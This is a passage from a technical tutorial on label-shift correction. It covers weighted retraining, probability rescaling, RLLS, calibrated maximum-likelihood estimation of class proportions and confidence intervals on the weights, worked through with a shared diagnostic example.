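### Retraining with weighted examples

Training normally minimises the average loss over the source examples, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. Under label shift, a classifier's average loss within a class is the same in the source as in the target, so

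```
average loss in the target = Σⱼ q(y=j) × (average loss on class j)
                           = Σⱼ p(y=j) × wⱼ × (average loss on class j)
```

The second line is a weighted average over source data, so minimising it trains a classifier for the target without target labels. In the shared example, the 1,000 training patients include 100 positives with a weight of 4 each and 900 negatives with a weight of 0.667 each. The positives then count as 400 patients and the negatives as 600, and missing one positive counts as much as six false alarms.

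Lipton and colleagues train a second classifier with the weighted loss. Their algorithm trains it only on the half of the labelled data that the first classifier learned from, but they used all of it in their experiments.

Weighting makes training noisier because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. The average squared weight in the source measures this effect. In the example, it is 0.10 × 16 + 0.90 × 0.444 = 2.0, so 1,000 weighted patients carry about as much information as 500 patients drawn from the target.

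### Rescaling the probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the target probabilities directly. A class's probability given the input is proportional to p(x | y) times the class's proportion, and only the proportion changes, by a factor of w. Therefore

```
q(y=i | x) = wᵢ p(y=i | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(y=j | x)
```

For a flagged patient, whose source probability of disease is 0.61, the corrected probability is 4 × 0.61 / (4 × 0.61 + 0.667 × 0.39) = 0.90. For an unflagged patient, the probability rises from 0.034 to 0.17.

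With two classes, rescaling multiplies the odds of disease by the ratio of the weights, here 4 / 0.667 = 6. A patient in the target is then more likely sick than healthy if the source probability exceeds 1/7, or 14%, so rescaling is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 50% to 14%. This changes no decisions if the classifier outputs only 61% or 3.4%. Suppose instead that the classifier can identify a doubtful group of unflagged patients that makes up 10% of the source and has a 20% chance of disease there. In the target, the group's chance of disease is 60%. Flagging these patients as well would lower accuracy in the source from 92.5% to 86.5% but raise it in the target from 85% to 87.7%.

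Rescaling takes almost no computation, and the user can repeat it whenever the weights change. If the source probabilities are exactly right, no retrained classifier can be more accurate in the target. Retraining can do better when the model is too simple to get the probabilities right. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line can't match the whole curve, but weighting moves its errors to where they matter less.

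### Why rescaling needs calibrated probabilities

Unlike BBSE, rescaling assumes each predicted probability is accurate. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives the doubtful group a 2% chance of disease instead of 20%. Rescaling raises this to 11%, so the classifier still doesn't flag them, although 60% of them are sick.

Rescaling can also make an uncalibrated classifier worse. If an underconfident classifier gives every unflagged patient a 20% chance of disease when the true chance is 3.4%, rescaling with the correct weights raises this to 60%. The classifier then flags everyone, and its accuracy in the target falls from 85% to 40%. Alexandari and colleagues left rescaling with BBSE and RLLS weights out of their results because it sometimes lowered accuracy when the probabilities were uncalibrated.

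They did report results for rescaling with maximum-likelihood weights. In one test, on eye photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%. Rescaling raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration. With 1,500 labelled examples for calibration, the gain was 2.7 points using temperature scaling, which divides all the network's raw scores by one constant, and 4.6 points using a method that corrects a separate bias for each class. Part of the difference comes from better weights, because maximum likelihood also uses the calibrated probabilities to estimate them.

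### Applying only part of the estimated shift

Noisy weights can do more harm than no correction. After estimating the shift with the penalty Δ, RLLS therefore applies only a fraction λ of it:

```
ŵ = 1 + λθ̂,   with λ between 0 and 1
```

Setting λ to 0 leaves the classifier uncorrected, and setting it to 1 applies the estimated weights in full. In the shared example, λ = 0.5 gives weights of 2.5 and 0.833, which correspond to 25% positives, halfway between the source and target proportions. After rescaling with these weights, the classifier gives a flagged patient an 82% chance of disease.

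Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of a classifier retrained with these weights, for any loss between 0 and 1. With high probability,

```
target loss − best target loss ≤ learning error + (1 − λ)‖θ‖ + λ × (weight error)
```

where "best" means the lowest target loss of any classifier of the type in use, such as any network of a given design.

The *learning error* comes from training on a finite sample, and would remain even if the user knew the true weights. One part is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well classifiers of this type can fit random noise. The other part grows with the size of the weights. In the example, with 1,000 training patients, this part alone is 0.15 at 90% confidence.

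The term (1 − λ)‖θ‖ is the shift left uncorrected, and the last term is λ times the limit on ‖θ̂ − θ‖ from the previous section. Together they limit the error in the weights that the classifier actually uses:

```
ŵ − w = λθ̂ − θ = λ(θ̂ − θ) − (1 − λ)θ
```

The length of this vector is at most the sum of the two terms. An error in a class's weight affects the average loss only in proportion to the class's share of the training data, and these shares sum to one, so the effect on the loss can't exceed the length of the vector.

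The bound is very loose. With λ = 0 in the example, the middle term is 3.0, although a loss between 0 and 1 can exceed the best by at most 1. Multiplying each weight error by its class's source proportion would reduce the term to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. In the version with a doubtful group, leaving the shift uncorrected lowers accuracy by 0.027 (2.7 percentage points).

### The rule for choosing λ

The bound is linear in λ, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. Full correction gives the lower bound if the weight error is smaller than ‖θ‖. The user doesn't know ‖θ‖, so Azizzadenesheli and colleagues replace it with θ_max, the largest shift that the user wants to guard against. Dropping the constants, the logarithms and one of the smaller terms from the weight error gives

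```
(1/σ_min) × (θ_max/√n + 1/√m) ≤ θ_max
                         1/√m ≤ θ_max (σ_min − 1/√n)
                            m ≥ 1 / (θ_max² (σ_min − 1/√n)²)
```

The rule sets λ to 1 if m reaches this threshold and to 0 otherwise. (The paper's experiments section repeats the formula with the number of target cases inside the bracket instead of n, presumably a misprint.) The table gives the shared classifier's threshold for θ_max = 3, about the size of the shift from 10% to 40% positives, and for θ_max = 0.2, about the size of a shift from 10% to 12%.

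| Labelled examples, n | Target cases needed, θ_max = 3 | Target cases needed, θ_max = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | never | never |
| 300 | 1,000 | 220,000 |
| 500 | 200 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 18,000 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 8,400 |

With 200 labelled examples, 1/√n is 0.071, which is larger than σ_min (0.068), so the bracket is negative and no number of target cases is enough. The final formula squares the bracket, which removes the minus sign, so a program that applied it without first checking the sign would return about 19,000.

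These thresholds are rough. Restoring the smaller term raises 83 to 163. With all the constants and logarithms included, as the previous section showed, the bound supports correction only above roughly 13,000 labelled patients. Yet for a large shift, even the simplified rule is too strict. With 200 labelled patients and unlimited target data, the rule excludes correction, but correcting is clearly worthwhile because the true shift is 30 points and the estimated share of positives has a standard error of only about 6.5 points.

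The rule also depends heavily on θ_max. If the user allows for a shift of 3 and the true shift is 0.2, the rule starts using the weights at 83 target cases instead of 18,000. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues therefore suggest an intermediate λ when m is only a little above the threshold.

There is a more general reason to prefer intermediate values. The bound adds the two errors as if they always pointed in the same direction, but noise is as likely to offset the uncorrected shift as to add to it. If the estimate is unbiased, the λ that minimises the expected squared error of the weights with two classes is

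```
λ = shift² / (shift² + standard error²)
```

where both quantities refer to the proportion of positives. With 1,000 labelled and 50 target patients, the best λ for the shift from 10% to 40% is 0.89, since the standard error is 10.5 points. For a shift from 10% to 15%, the standard error is 7.8 points and the best λ is 0.29. The user has to guess the size of the shift here too, but a wrong guess changes λ gradually instead of switching it between 0 and 1.

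### The experiment with partial weights

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested different values of λ in 2019 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 1,000 source examples. Five of the ten digits each made up 1% of the source, while all ten were equally common in the target. Retraining without weights gave the most accurate classifier when there were very few target cases. An intermediate λ was best from about 10 to 500 target cases, and full weighting was best above 1,000. Full weighting needed fewer target cases to become the best option when the classifier used to estimate the weights was better. In a second test, with 5,000 training examples and a different kind of shift, it became the best option after several hundred target cases.

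These results support partial correction but not the published rule. The rarest digits made up 1% of the source, so σ_min was at most 0.01, while 1/√n was at least 0.032. The rule would have set λ to 0 for any number of target cases, although full weighting worked best with more than 1,000. The experiment used a small network and an easy task, so the sample sizes at which λ should change probably don't apply to other problems. Simulated shifts, which the previous section recommended for choosing the penalty, can also be used to choose λ.

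### Weighted training of large networks

Weighted retraining can also fail to improve accuracy even when the weights are correct. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that retraining with the true weights gave about the same accuracy as retraining without weights.

Byrd and Lipton had found the same pattern more widely. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs was about the same for most of the networks as for an unweighted one. In a test with simulated label shift, weighting improved accuracy early in training, but the benefit then faded.

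The explanation is that a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade errors on one class against errors on another. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, still rewards greater confidence, so the network's raw scores keep growing. Let z be the margin by which the score for the correct class exceeds the other. For large z the loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight of w turns this into

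```
w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))
```

A weight of 6 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 6, about 1.8. This reduction matters when margins are around 3, but hardly at all when they have grown to 50.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, weighted and unweighted training of a linear classifier converge to the same boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples. The weights affect only how fast training gets there. Convergence may be slow, because the bound on the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. When the classes overlap, the weights permanently shift the boundary.

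Researchers disagree about whether a different loss would help. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to the exponential in the cross-entropy loss, not the size of the network. They use a loss that falls as a power of the margin z, such as 1/z. With 1/z, doubling every margin halves every example's loss, so the balance between the classes stays the same as the margins grow. On image data, their weighted loss was up to 9% more accurate than weighted cross-entropy.

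However, the exponential can't be the only cause. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that very wide networks trained with squared loss, which has no exponential, also end up close to the unweighted solution. The proof for linear models shows why. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the model, and if there are more dimensions than examples, only one such combination fits every example exactly. The weights therefore change only the path to that solution. The paper also shows that regularisation, which penalises large parameters, helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

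Later work also finds that weights matter as long as the model has not fitted all its training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model of the network, training with or without weights reaches the same final solution. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that weighting brings the training loss closer to the error that matters, but that long enough training without weights can sometimes make up for the imbalance.

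Another option is to retrain only the last layer of the network, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights do work there, but that the correct importance weights are too weak when data are scarce. Their aim was to make the error rates of two classes equal, for which the usual weight ratio is the ratio of the class proportions. For a rare class with proportion π and a last layer with d inputs per labelled example, their formula is

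```
best weight ratio = R + (R − 1) × d / (2π − d),   where R = (1 − π)/π
```

With 10% positives, R is 9, but if there is one input for every ten examples (d = 0.1), the best ratio is 17. If d is 0.2 or more, no ratio makes the error rates equal. The formula assumes bell-shaped classes and squared loss. On real images, Stromberg and colleagues had to count only the few dimensions in which the inputs varied substantially, and even then the formula predicted the best ratio only roughly. But with 20 labelled examples, it gave a clearly lower error for the worse-off class than the usual ratio. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger weights worked better with their loss. In one setting, their theory uses the cube of the correct ratio, so 9 would become 729.

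### Choosing a route and checking the result

For a large network, rescaling calibrated probabilities is usually better than retraining, because it takes effect however long the network has trained. Alexandari and colleagues cited Byrd and Lipton's findings as one reason not to retrain. Retraining remains reasonable for small models, for the last layer alone, and for short fine-tuning. Byrd and Lipton note that people usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, while the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle.

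In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty (a form of regularisation) and batch normalisation also preserved part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class also changed the predictions, so a user with plenty of data could discard negatives until the class proportions match the estimated target. In the shared example, that means keeping all 100 positives and only 150 of the 900 negatives.

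Byrd and Lipton ask how a user could choose the stopping time or the strength of the penalty in a principled way. Under label shift, one way is to compute the weighted accuracy on held-out source examples, which estimates accuracy in the target. For the original classifier, this estimate is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 85%. The user can compare different stopping times and penalties in the same way, and can also compare retraining with rescaling, but errors in the weights will affect these comparisons too.

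The user should not apply both weighted retraining and rescaling in full. If the retraining has worked, the new classifier already gives a flagged patient a 90% chance of disease, and rescaling would wrongly raise it to 98%. If the network has ignored the weights, rescaling is still necessary. The average prediction on held-out source data, weighted by class, helps distinguish the two cases. It should be close to 40% if the retrained classifier's probabilities suit the target, compared with 21% for the original calibrated classifier.

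## Choosing between inversion, RLLS and calibrated maximum likelihood

BBSE and RLLS use only the predicted share of each class in the target data. The main alternative, maximum likelihood, uses the classifier's probabilities for every target case and chooses the class proportions that make those predictions most probable. Maximum likelihood gives the most accurate weights in most published comparisons, but only if the user calibrates the classifier first.

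### How maximum likelihood estimates the proportions

The method of Saerens and colleagues starts from the source proportions and repeats two steps. It rescales each target case's probabilities with the current weights, as in the previous section, and then averages the results to get new proportions. Writing πᵢ for the current estimate of class i's target proportion, the steps are

```
rescale:   find q(y=i | x) from the current weights, wᵢ = πᵢ / p(y=i)
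average:   new πᵢ = mean of q(y=i | x) over the m target cases
```

In the shared example, suppose the classifier outputs calibrated probabilities of 61% for flagged patients and 3.4% for the rest. The estimated share of positives starts at 10%. The first round raises it to 21%, which is the simple average from the first section, and later rounds give 30%, 35%, 37% and 39%. The estimate settles at 40%, where the rescaled probabilities average to the proportions used to rescale them. No step inverts a matrix, and the estimated proportions are never negative and always sum to one.

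Saerens and colleagues developed the method to improve predictions for individual cases. As Moreo notes, quantification researchers have adopted it for its by-product, the final proportions. They often call it EMQ, after expectation-maximisation, the general algorithm its two steps follow. Machine-learning papers call it EM or MLLS.

The two steps climb towards the maximum of a simple function. Under label shift, the probability of an input in the target is the sum of p(x | y=i) πᵢ over the classes. Bayes' rule replaces p(x | y=i) with p(y=i | x) p(x) / p(y=i), so the log-likelihood of the target data is

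```
constant + Σₓ log( Σᵢ p(y=i | x) πᵢ / p(y=i) )
```

Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of the proportions, so the sum is concave. Alexandari and colleagues prove this and conclude that the method can't get stuck at a local maximum and that any standard optimiser can replace the two steps.

### Why it needs calibrated probabilities

The formula assumes that p(y | x) is correct. If the classifier in the example outputs 99% and 1%, maximum likelihood estimates 34% positives in the target instead of 40%, and more data will not correct this error.

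The usual remedy, temperature scaling, can make matters worse. It adjusts only one constant, so the two reported probabilities here must stay equally far from 50%. The best fit is 92.5% and 7.5%, because the classifier classifies 92.5% of source patients correctly. These probabilities average 17% across the source patients, but only 10% of those patients are positive.

*Bias-corrected temperature scaling* adds a separate constant for each class. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, the calibrated probability is proportional to

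```
exp( zᵢ / T + bᵢ )
```

The user chooses T and the biases bᵢ to make the labels of the held-out source examples as probable as possible. In the example, T = 2.42 and a bias that lowers the log-odds of disease by 1.45 give exactly 61% and 3.4%. With two classes, the method is the same as the older Platt scaling. *Vector scaling* also gives each class its own multiplier.

The user must also supply the source proportions, p(y=i), by counting labels or by averaging the classifier's predictions on the validation set. The table shows the estimated weight for positives under each choice.

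| Reports if flagged / if not | Source proportions from | Weight, no shift (truth 1) | Weight, target (truth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 (uncalibrated) | Labels | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 (uncalibrated) | Average prediction | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 0.925 / 0.075 (temperature scaling) | Labels | 4.17 | 10.00 |
| 0.925 / 0.075 (temperature scaling) | Average prediction | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0.61 / 0.034 (bias-corrected) | Either | 1.00 | 4.00 |

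With temperature scaling and label counts, the method estimates that every target patient is sick. Alexandari and colleagues saw a similar failure on the retinopathy photographs from the previous section. With 1,000 labelled examples and temperature scaling, label counts lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, while average predictions raised it by 2.3. They therefore recommend average predictions, and prove that only this choice guarantees an estimate of no shift when there is none.

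Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where label counts gave better weights. The first two rows of the table show that this can happen under a real shift. The disagreement matters little after bias-corrected calibration, because fitting the biases makes the average predicted probability of each class equal its share of the labels in the calibration data.

### The first comparisons

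The original BBSE experiments did not include calibrated maximum likelihood. Lipton and colleagues set aside an earlier likelihood method because it needed a model of the inputs in each class, which is impractical for images. They compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which reweights the source inputs to resemble the target inputs. On MNIST, BBSE's error fell faster as the dataset grew. The comparison stopped at 8,000 examples because kernel mean matching has to invert a matrix with a row for every example, which was not feasible for larger datasets.

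Azizzadenesheli and colleagues then compared RLLS with BBSE, using 20 simulated datasets for each size of shift. RLLS generally had the lower error, and the difference grew with the size of the shift. For large shifts and large target samples, they report that its error was about ten times smaller. On MNIST with only one or two rare classes, the methods performed about equally.

Many of these tests made some classes rare in the source and kept the target balanced. Rare source classes make σ_min small, and the penalty acts when σ_min is small. Later comparisons mostly kept the source balanced and shifted the target, and the two methods often differ much less in that setting. The software may also explain part of a reported difference, since Li and colleagues note that some versions of both methods require valid proportions.

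### Likelihood against inversion and RLLS

Alexandari and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of all three methods, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the retinopathy photographs. For each CIFAR dataset, they trained ten networks and ran ten trials per network. They drew the target class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are. With α = 0.1, a minority of the classes make up most of the target, and with α = 10, all classes stay fairly common. They used the same held-out examples for calibration and to estimate the confusion matrix.

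The next table gives the median squared error of the weights, averaged over classes. The "no correction" column gives the expected error from setting every weight to 1, calculated from the design. "Calibrated" means bias-corrected temperature scaling, with soft predictions for inversion and RLLS. n is the number of labelled examples and, in the CIFAR rows but not the retinopathy rows, also the number of target cases.

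| Test | No correction | Inversion, hard | RLLS, hard | Likelihood, uncalibrated | Inversion, calibrated | RLLS, calibrated | Likelihood, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1, n = 8,000 | 4.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0080 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1, n = 7,000 | 9.0 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 1.80 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 10, n = 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.088 |
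| Retinopathy, 50% healthy, n = 500 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 1.08 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Retinopathy, 90% healthy, n = 500 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Retinopathy, 90% healthy, n = 1,500 | 0.33 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.010 |

Calibrated maximum likelihood has the lowest error in four of the six rows, and its lead is largest under severe shift. Under mild shift on CIFAR-10 (α = 10), the calibrated versions of all three methods have errors within about 10% of each other.

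Without calibration, likelihood was usually the worst of the three. Temperature scaling alone helped little on CIFAR-10. With α = 0.1 and 8,000 examples, likelihood had an error of 0.0069, compared with 0.0009 for soft RLLS. The exception is the retinopathy test with 50% healthy eyes, where likelihood did best even without calibration.

RLLS also had a lower error than calibrated likelihood on CIFAR-100 under mild shift with 10,000 examples (0.073 against 0.088). Assuming no shift would have given an error of about 0.10, and plain inversion with hard predictions had twice that. RLLS pulls its estimate towards no shift, which is close to the truth in this test.

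In the retinopathy rows, the RLLS penalty helped in some settings and hurt in others. With 500 labelled examples and 90% healthy eyes, inversion with hard predictions was barely better than no correction, and RLLS cut the error from 0.32 to 0.05. With 1,500 examples and calibrated soft predictions, inversion was reliable, and the penalty raised the error from 0.014 to 0.022. With 50% healthy eyes and 500 examples, both inversion and RLLS were worse than no correction.

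Better calibration scores don't always mean better weights. Many papers measure calibration by the *expected calibration error*, which usually checks only the probability of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 examples, temperature scaling scored slightly better on this measure than vector scaling (1.07% against 1.18%), but under severe shift the likelihood estimates based on temperature scaling had 15 times the squared error. The negative log-likelihood of held-out labels, which penalises low probabilities for the true class, ranked the two methods correctly. Alexandari and colleagues found that it was generally the better guide.

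### Why likelihood wins

Garg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the finer predictions used in maximum likelihood. In their account, methods in this family differ in how they summarise each input and how they match the target summaries to a mixture of the source classes. BBSE summarises an input by its predicted class and matches by solving linear equations. Maximum likelihood uses calibrated probabilities for all classes and matches by maximising the log-likelihood.

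One experiment separated the effect of the estimator from the effect of finer calibration by running maximum likelihood on the coarse summary, using the class frequencies in each row of the confusion matrix as the calibrated probabilities. The error was about the same as BBSE's across all the datasets, sample sizes and shifts tested. With finer calibrated probabilities, the squared error was between a tenth and a half as large.

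A short calculation shows why the coarse versions agree. When the summary is the predicted class, the log-likelihood per target case is, apart from a constant,

```
Σᵢ rᵢ log( (Cw)ᵢ )
```

The entries of Cw sum to one, so the likelihood is largest when Cw = r, the equation BBSE solves. Maximum likelihood and inversion therefore give the same estimate unless inversion gives a negative proportion. The classifier in the shared example has only two outputs, so calibrated likelihood has no advantage over inversion there.

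Garg and colleagues tested how the level of detail in the class probabilities affects the error, using simulated data in which the inputs of two classes follow overlapping bell curves, centred at 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1. They knew the true class probabilities, grouped them into equal-sized bins, and gave every case the average of its bin. The error fell as the number of bins rose. With real data, however, more bins leave fewer labelled examples in each, so the calibration may overfit.

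How much precision inversion loses relative to likelihood depends on the target proportions. For these two curves, with the source fully known and a large target sample, inversion with a threshold at zero has 18% more variance than likelihood if half the target is positive, and 4.7 times the variance if only 1% is. In the 1% case, most of the scores above the threshold are false positives, while likelihood gives most weight to the few very high scores that negatives rarely reach. This fits the experiments, where likelihood's advantage grows with the shift.

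Garg and colleagues also bound the error of the likelihood weights. Leaving out constants, the bound is

```
weight error      ≤  (1/σ) × ( 1/√m + calibration error )
calibration error ≤  lowest error the calibration method can reach + 1/√n
```

Here σ measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, and corresponds to σ_min in BBSE. Coarser predictions make σ smaller. The important difference is that calibrated maximum likelihood has an error floor set by the lowest reachable calibration error, which more data does not reduce. BBSE has no such floor if label shift holds and C is invertible.

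The results of Alexandari and colleagues show the floor. On CIFAR-10 under severe shift, raising n from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the error of hard inversion from 0.0044 to 0.0013, but cut that of uncalibrated likelihood only from 0.0105 to 0.0080. On CIFAR-100 under mild shift, the error of calibrated likelihood stayed near 0.09 as n rose from 7,000 to 10,000, while that of RLLS fell from 0.11 to 0.07. With enough labelled data, inversion or RLLS should be more accurate than an imperfectly calibrated likelihood estimate.

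Maximum likelihood also has BBSE's other requirement, an invertible confusion matrix. Garg and colleagues prove that, with a calibrated classifier, it can identify the class proportions if the soft confusion matrix is invertible, which is the same condition soft BBSE needs. If the classifier is no better than chance at telling viral from bacterial pneumonia, neither method can recover their separate proportions.

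### Newer methods and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues propose LEIP, which replaces averages with counts. It first counts the predicted classes of the most confident target cases. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, rescales each one's probabilities with the proportions counted so far, and adds the most probable class to the count. Last, it rescales the probabilities of all the cases with the final proportions and counts again.

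The table gives its mean squared weight error on CIFAR-10, in thousandths, with 2,500 validation examples. Zhang and colleagues used a different network and reported means instead of medians, so these figures can't be compared with those above.

| Calibration | Shift | RLLS | Likelihood | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Severe (α = 0.1) | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | Severe | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
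| Bias-corrected | Severe | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Bias-corrected | Mild (α = 10) | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.33 |

LEIP did best after bias-corrected calibration, but RLLS still did best under severe shift without calibration or with only temperature scaling. Maximum likelihood's lead over RLLS was also inconsistent. With 4,000 validation examples and bias-corrected calibration, the two were level under severe shift, at 2.81 and 2.78.

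LEIP's results depend on an accurate classifier, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Because it counts classes, it cannot correct for the errors that remain after rescaling. In the shared example, all flagged patients have the same probability, and so do all unflagged ones, so LEIP could return only 0%, 31% or 100% positives. More data would not bring it to 40%. LEIP is a reasonable choice with an accurate image classifier but a poor one with a weak diagnostic test.

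*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* tested 24 methods on 40 datasets and found no overall winner. With more than two classes, the best methods included maximum likelihood and the soft confusion matrix with constrained least squares. Tuning the classifier helped maximum likelihood in particular. Methods that handle each class separately against the rest did poorly, even those that did well on two-class problems.

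*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) compared six methods on 42 datasets with 2 to 100 classes. It used 500 test samples per dataset and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 6.

| Method | Average rank, proportions | Average rank, weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging soft predictions | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Counting predictions | 4.6 | 4.5 |
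| BBSE | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Density method, standard | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Density method, new version | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The density methods learn from labelled data how the classifier's probabilities are distributed within each class, by placing a small bell curve on every labelled example. They then find the mixture of classes that makes the target probabilities most likely. They use the detail that BBSE discards, and they don't assume that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. The new version measures distances between probabilities by their ratios, so that 0.1% and 1% count as far apart. It was significantly better than maximum likelihood, but Moreo and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the standard version. Ranks don't show how large the differences in error are. The user also has to tune the width of the bell curves.

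For two classes, *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) introduces Precise Quantifier, which sorts the classifier's scores into bins. Its estimates were the most precise of the methods tested. Maximum likelihood was a close second, and the two had comparable absolute errors.

### A guide to choosing

The evidence supports calibrated maximum likelihood as the default when the classifier outputs probabilities and the user can fit a bias for each class. The main reasons to choose another method are poor calibration and a shift that is probably mild.

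| Situation | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| The classifier outputs only a class | Inversion, with constrained least squares if there are more than two classes |
| Two classes, neither rare in the target | Inversion or calibrated likelihood, whichever is easier |
| Two classes, one of them rare in the target | Calibrated likelihood or a binned method |
| About ten classes, mild shift, hundreds of labels per class | Soft inversion, RLLS or calibrated likelihood |
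| About ten classes, severe shift | Calibrated likelihood |
| Around 100 classes, 100 labels per class or fewer | Calibrated likelihood, or RLLS if the shift is probably mild |
| Probabilities that stay miscalibrated | RLLS or constrained soft inversion |

The number of classes matters because it determines how many values each method must estimate from the labelled examples. With 100 classes, a confusion matrix has 10,000 entries, so 7,000 labelled examples provide fewer than one per entry on average, whereas bias-corrected temperature scaling fits only 101 constants.

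A small labelled set is therefore not enough reason to avoid maximum likelihood. With 500 labelled examples, maximum likelihood beat RLLS on the retinopathy photographs. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used 500 validation examples and bias-corrected calibration, and the error under severe shift was 0.0014 for maximum likelihood and 0.0101 for RLLS.

Having few target cases is a problem for every method. RLLS can guard against this by applying only part of the estimated shift, and maximum likelihood can similarly use a prior distribution on the class proportions. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes MAPLS, a version of the two-step algorithm with such a prior. A suitable prior has the same effect as adding a few imaginary cases of each class to the average in the second step.

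The user can check the calibration on labelled source examples held out from fitting it. On these, the average predicted probability of each class should match the class's frequency, and the negative log-likelihood should be lower than before calibration. Soft inversion on the same data gives a second check with very little extra computation. If its estimate differs from the likelihood estimate by more than sampling noise can explain, the calibration is the first thing to examine.

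## Putting confidence bounds on the weights

An error in the weights usually reduces a retrained classifier's accuracy only slightly. It matters more when a guarantee depends on the weights, as with the prediction sets mentioned earlier, which are meant to include the true class 90% of the time.

To build the sets, the user scores how badly the classifier's output fits the true class of each labelled source case, then finds the threshold below which 90% of the scores lie. Under label shift, each case counts towards the 90% in proportion to the weight of its class. The set for a new case contains every class whose score is below the threshold.

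Wrong weights give the wrong threshold. Suppose that with the correct threshold the sets miss the true class for 16% of positives and 6% of negatives, which gives an overall miss rate of 10% in a target population with 40% positives. A user who estimates only 25% positives will calculate a miss rate of 8.5% and choose a stricter threshold. If this raises the two class rates to 19% and 7%, the user will calculate an overall rate of exactly 10%, but the true rate will be 11.8%.

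This explains the shortfall that Li and colleagues found with 100 source and 100 target cases. Over 1,000 repetitions, coverage centred on the intended 90% with the true weights but fell clearly below it with BBSE weights. The gap was smaller in another of their simulations, with five classes and a sample size of only 50, where average coverage with BBSE weights was 89.7%. But an average near 90% doesn't guarantee similar coverage for a user's single sample, because samples that overestimate a weight offset those that underestimate it.

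The easier methods for putting confidence bounds on the weights are approximate, and the ones that hold at any sample size give wider intervals.

### The large-sample formula

With two classes, the quickest interval to compute is the estimated share of positives plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the estimate's large-sample distribution, assuming that the labelled and unlabelled samples are independent and that J is not zero.

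Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version, which Lang and Reiczigel published for disease surveys in 2014. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so 14 positives flagged out of 20 become 15 out of 22. It also adds about two of each to the target predictions and moves the centre of the interval. The table shows both versions for the shared example with 5,000 target patients.

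| Labelled patients | Plain interval | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (200 positive) | 35.5% to 44.5% | 35.9% to 44.9% |
| 200 (20 positive) | 27.1% to 52.9% | 30.5% to 56.8% |

The adjusted interval is higher because overestimating the true positive rate causes a larger error in the estimated share of positives than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true positive rate is really 60% instead of 70%, the share of positives is 47%, 7 points above the estimate. If it is really 80%, the share is only 5 points below the estimate. With 2,000 labelled patients, the adjusted interval corresponds to weights of 3.6 to 4.5.

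Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval by simulating the earlier judge, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. The interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at all 21 levels of true accuracy they tried. An interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels.

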